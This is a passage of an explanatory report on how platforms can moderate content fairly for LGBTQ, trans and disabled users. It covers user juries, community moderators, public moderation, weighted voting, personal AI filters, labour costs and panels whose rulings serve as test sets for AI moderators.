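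A platform with millions of users needs a more elaborate method, such as the collective dialogue systems described in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024). In Polis, one such system, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements each group supports. On a rule about reclaimed slurs, it might show that gay users fall into two camps, a split that a single majority vote would hide.

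These systems need trained staff, and a thorough analysis typically takes dozens of hours per dialogue. Goldberg and colleagues add that too many organisations run a dialogue as an experiment and never repeat it. The platform can also ignore the result. Kojah and colleagues urge companies to design features with marginalised users, but concede that companies have little incentive to do so.

Pressure from users sometimes gives platforms an incentive to change their rules. In the 1990s, the internet service AOL could throw members off for using the word "transsexual", so trans members met in chat rooms called "The Gazebo". One of them, Gwendolyn Ann Smith, eventually persuaded AOL to allow discussion of trans issues. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) tell her story in *Trans-Centered Moderation*.

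The same paper describes Aegis, a shared warning system for LGBTQ-friendly communities on the chat service Discord and for streamers on Twitch. Rosa Chapperri, a member of a trans and non-binary community, built it after a similar system collapsed. A moderator who spots a troll posts the username and the reason for a ban. A bot adds the account's picture, ID number and creation date, and sends the warning to every community that follows the Aegis channel. Each community's moderators can then ban the account before it reaches their community.

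Aegis spreads mistaken warnings as efficiently as accurate ones. If one moderator mistakes a trans woman's angry reply for trolling, she could lose access to a dozen communities in an evening, including the ones where she would have gone for support. Thach and colleagues give no figures on how often this happens or how much abuse the system stops.

The Digital Services Act contains a more formal channel. Under Article 22, national regulators can recognise expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give their notices priority. An LGBTQ association could apply for this status so that it does not have to rely on knowing someone inside the company. But the scheme covers only illegal content, so it does not help the man whose clip the platform wrongly removed.

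### Juries of users

A user jury judges a disputed post by vote. The jurors may vote blind, without seeing one another's answers, or discuss the case first. *Digital Jurors* (2025) examines blind voting on two large Chinese platforms, Douyin and Sina Weibo. According to The Living Library, the shopping site Taobao set up its jury in 2012 to handle a growing number of disputes, and now often uses it for second-hand sales. Taobao shows that juries can work at scale, but judging a dispute over faulty goods requires much less cultural knowledge than judging one over a slur.

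Juries may also be less popular than their supporters hope. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries, although the researchers had expected juries to do well because of their independence. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it, so someone whose post is removed will probably resent a jury's verdict too.

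A small minority faces a more basic problem, which is arithmetic. If 6 per cent of users are lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) and a platform draws 12 jurors at random, the chance that none of them is LGB is

$$0.94^{12} \approx 48\%.$$

Only about 16 per cent of juries would have two or more LGB members. In Chen and Lee's simulations, majority votes protected LGB users equally only when most moderators were LGB. Chen and Lee suggest that selective empathy may be one reason. People may notice a harm more readily when it resembles their own group's experience.

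A jury for the Pride clip would therefore have to include far more gay users than a random draw would. An LGBTQ association could recruit volunteers without giving the platform their names, so the platform would not need to ask everyone about their sexuality.

Another difficulty with deliberation is that the first person to speak may sway the rest. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) devised a way to check for this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* They changed the pseudonyms jurors saw, so the same people could judge a similar case together without realising they had met before. A platform could run the same check with two similar clips.

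### Moderators who belong to the community

The creators whom Thach and colleagues interviewed for *Trans-Centered Moderation* put the affected group in charge of daily decisions. In 2021 and 2022 the researchers held 104 interviews with 115 people who had made apps, forums, games and other technology for trans people. About 80 per cent of the creators were trans themselves. From their accounts, the researchers derived "trans-centred moderation", which has four parts:

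- Moderators vet new users and content for transphobia.
- Trans people moderate matters that require knowledge of trans life.
- Designers accept that technology can't cure transphobia by itself.
- Members share in governing the community.

The vetting can take a lot of work. The makers of TranZap, where trans people review doctors, were building a system that would hold each review until a moderator had read it. Trans Family Network, which connects trans people with allies who can help them, asks applicants for long written answers, checks their social media and gives them a trustworthiness score. Vetting can also fail. Trans Peer Network, a support group, welcomed a supposed activist who turned out to be a serial abuser with a history of defrauding trans organisations. Members then lost trust in the volunteers who had let the person in.

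Trans moderators don't always agree either. One creator expected disputes about language with no right answer, like the annotators' disagreements about reclaimed slurs. Thach and colleagues recommend that platforms hire several moderators from each group, with different backgrounds, instead of treating one moderator as the group's spokesperson.

The interviews are good evidence of what trans creators do and why, but weak evidence that their practices work, because the researchers spoke to the people who built the systems and not to their users. The vast majority of interviewees lived in the United States. More than three-quarters were white, so the practices may suit trans people of colour less well.

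Gilbert (2023) joined the volunteer moderators of r/AskHistorians, a strictly run subreddit for questions about history, and took notes from January 2020 to March 2021 for *Towards Intersectional Moderation*. The moderators read her draft, added their own comments as footnotes and voted on its publication.

Gilbert's term "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that American anti-discrimination law could protect Black men and white women yet fail Black women. Intersectional moderation means asking who holds power in a dispute, including any power the moderators have, before applying a rule that looks neutral.

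One of her cases shows how hard this is. A user accused a leading historian, and a former moderator called Andy, of being white supremacists. The team banned the user temporarily, and then permanently after a hostile reply. One moderator, Claire, objected to treating an accusation of racism like any other insult, especially since the user seemed to be a person of colour. Viktoria, a trans woman on the team, answered that anyone can invent an identity on Reddit. She hides her own identity for safety, and feared that a policy of reading identity from profiles would pressure people like her to come out. Gilbert at first disagreed with Viktoria but later decided she was right.

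The team meant well but didn't always involve affected people. After police murdered George Floyd in 2020, the moderators, none of whom was Black, wrote a history of police violence against Black Americans. They considered consulting outside experts but decided against it, partly because they felt they had to hurry. They also restricted posting to protest against racism on Reddit, and by the next day 90 other subreddits had shut down too. Reddit's chief executive soon announced plans to address hate explicitly in its rules. The protest probably helped, though Reddit was under plenty of other pressure that week.

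Gilbert studied one unusually dedicated team as a colleague of its members. The study presents mostly the moderators' view of the users whose answers they removed. One of these users, an expert contributor, complained that whether a long answer stayed up depended on a private discussion that its writer could not see or join.

### When moderation happens in public

Making decisions visible is one response to that complaint. In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach and colleagues compared two versions of this by spending about ten hours a week on r/FTM and in two categories of Twitch streams for five weeks in summer 2021.

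On Reddit, a removed post usually disappears, and other members learn about the decision only if the post's author objects or a moderator explains. On Twitch, the chat shows that a moderator has deleted a message. Some streamers also hold "unban appeals", in which they read out requests from banned viewers. One asked the audience to vote by posting an angel or a devil.

Users can also hold a platform to account by publicising its decisions. Twitch banned Sukesha Ray, an Asian American streamer, after she accidentally exposed part of her breast. A month later she returned and told her viewers about the case, which few people would otherwise have heard of. She had fought the ban with legal help, and she and some viewers said that Twitch tolerated worse from streamers who earned it more money.

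But most of the appeals the researchers watched denied any wrongdoing or added further abuse. Reading them out gave harassers a second audience and made the streamer face the insult again. The moderators of r/FTM did the opposite when bots with transphobic names began following and threatening trans users across Reddit. They asked members to report the accounts privately, keep all discussion in one thread and not post screenshots. Reddit did little until the website Jezebel reported on the attacks.

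Together, the two cases suggest publishing the decision and the reason while keeping the abusive text out of sight. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, more than a third of whom did not understand why. Explanations burden moderators too. Gilbert found that a public notice is the quickest to send but attracts abuse from angry users, while a private one takes more work. Software could send routine notices, since the 2025 study also cites research in which explanations improved users' later behaviour whether a person or a bot had written them.

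Both sites suffered badly from organised attacks in the summer of 2021, so the balance between accountability and harm may look better in a calmer period. Much of the work also stays hidden, even on Twitch. *Moderation Visibility* (2021), based on interviews with 21 Twitch volunteers, contrasts their public activity in chat with the coordination and sanctions that viewers never see.

### When members vote on the rules

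Collective governance gives users the most say in decisions. Delilah D'Lune, one of the creators in the trans technology study, wanted a platform where every participant could propose, discuss and vote on rules. She expected a majority group to emerge and planned to give smaller groups an equal say.

Without that correction, voting can silence the people it should help. When two Indigenous moderators of r/AskHistorians wrote a post about Columbus Day, readers upvoted the post but downvoted one author's comments supporting reparations. Reddit shows unpopular comments less prominently. Gilbert suggests giving some votes more weight.

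An invented community shows the effect. It has 1,000 members, 50 of them gay, and votes on allowing reclaimed slurs. Forty-five of the gay members vote in favour, as do 300 of the other 950. The proposal fails with 34.5 per cent. If each group's result counts for half, it passes:

$$0.5 \times \frac{45}{50} + 0.5 \times \frac{300}{950} \approx 61\%$$

Someone then has to decide who counts as gay. The subreddit r/BlackPeopleTwitter reserves some threads for people of colour, who qualify by sending the moderators a photograph of their arm. Gilbert thinks this gives some protection while preserving anonymity, but she acknowledges that classifying people by appearance is a problem. Moderators also couldn't use a photograph to verify someone's sexuality or many disabilities.

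Self-government also helps hate groups, which run their own communities by the same methods. A platform that lets communities set their own rules therefore still needs a minimum standard for everyone.

### Filters that one person controls

A personal filter gives users full control, but only over what they themselves see. For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 23 disabled social media users about such tools in short interviews, then in eight focus groups where participants saw mock-ups of AI filters for ableist abuse.

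Most participants preferred switching off particular kinds of abuse, such as sexual comments or accusations of faking a disability, to using a slider for intensity. One compared the slider to asking whether someone had only "mildly" punched you. One called an insult that AI had rewritten politely "diet ableism", and participants preferred a content warning they could click through.

Most participants did not trust software to recognise ableism. They expected it to hide posts by friends who call themselves "cripple", and asked for an undo button and a list of exempt accounts. Word filters had already caused them problems. One woman who blocked "herbal" to stop strangers recommending herbal cures wondered which remarks about tea she was missing. Another said she was constantly adding new spellings of the same insults.

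The main objection to personal filters is that this upkeep makes the person under attack do the platform's work. The insult also remains visible to the target's followers, and its author faces no consequences. A filter may even hide a death threat from the person who most needs to see it, so Heung and colleagues recommend notifying users about threats. Several participants wanted the warnings shown to everyone, so that other readers would learn what ableism looks like.

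A platform could also treat the filters as reports and send a comment to a reviewer when many disabled users' filters have hidden it. This would return some of the work to the platform. Nobody in the study used a working version of any of these designs, so their effect on well-being is unknown.

### The work, and who pays for it

Filters make moderators' labour easy to see, but every arrangement here depends on it. Gilbert's colleagues argued for days over a single borderline answer. One moderator across the Pacific would wake to 300 to 600 messages, with an hour to read them before work. During the dispute about Andy, the team lost three moderators in a week. A man had written the ban message, but Claire was the one criticised for it. He later attributed this partly to her being a woman.

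The team encouraged members to take breaks and rotated the job of managing conflict so it didn't always fall to the same person. Gilbert also recommends mediators from outside the team. Rotation spreads the strain but can't reduce the total, and a small community soon runs out of people to share it.

Paying jurors is the more direct answer, and it looks affordable for disputed posts. Suppose users appealed 1 per cent of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and 12 jurors spent five minutes each on every appeal. That would take 238,000 hours, roughly what 240 full-time workers do in six months. At 20 dollars an hour, the jurors would cost under 5 million dollars, plus the cost of recruiting and supporting them. Juries for all 23.8 million removals would need about 24,000 workers, so scale rules out collective decisions on every post but not on contested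 ones.

### Capture and division

Organised groups will try to take over any process that has real power. Random selection is a strong defence when the pool is large. If a hostile group makes up 10 per cent of the pool, it will win a majority on a 12-person jury about once in 20,000 cases. The defence is weakest for the groups that need special panels, because their pools are smaller. If 80 of the 200 people in a pool of self-declared gay users are hostile, they will control roughly one jury in six. Recruiting through an association makes this harder, but gives the association power over who counts as a member.

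A panel can divide even when its members are honest. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports an experiment based on systems like X's Community Notes, in which users write notes to correct or add context to posts. The experimenters compared how much notes improved in teams with different mixes of political views, and told only some participants their partner's politics. They concluded that diversity does not automatically improve the result, and that revealing people's politics limits the benefit of working together. Something similar might happen on a panel about slurs if gay jurors announce their sexuality. But they are invited for their experience, so hiding it completely would defeat the purpose.

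### Rulings as test cases

Panels can influence many more posts than they read if platforms use their rulings to test AI moderators. The platform would ask members of an affected group to judge a varied set of posts, keep the set out of the AI's training data, and run each new model on it before release. A set of 400 posts, the size that Sabadin and colleagues' estimate calls for, would take five people about 67 hours in total if each spent two minutes on every post.

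The record should include how the votes split. If the panel divides three to two on the Pride clip, the AI would not be clearly wrong to keep or remove it, and the post is a good candidate for human review. If all five would keep it, removing it is a clear mistake. The set also needs new posts regularly, as language changes, and the platform should pay for each round.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these arrangements against ordinary moderation by counting wrongful removals and missed abuse for a marginalised group. The closest studies measure how legitimate a process seems or simulate its results. Tools for a real trial exist, such as *CivilServant* (Matias and Mou, 2018), software that lets online communities and their moderators test their own policies and repeat one another's experiments. A community could randomly send half of its disputed posts to the usual moderators and half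 to a paid panel of affected members. A separate group of members would then judge every decision without knowing who had made it. This group should include people whom the panel's organisers did not recruit, because friends of the panel would tend to share its views.
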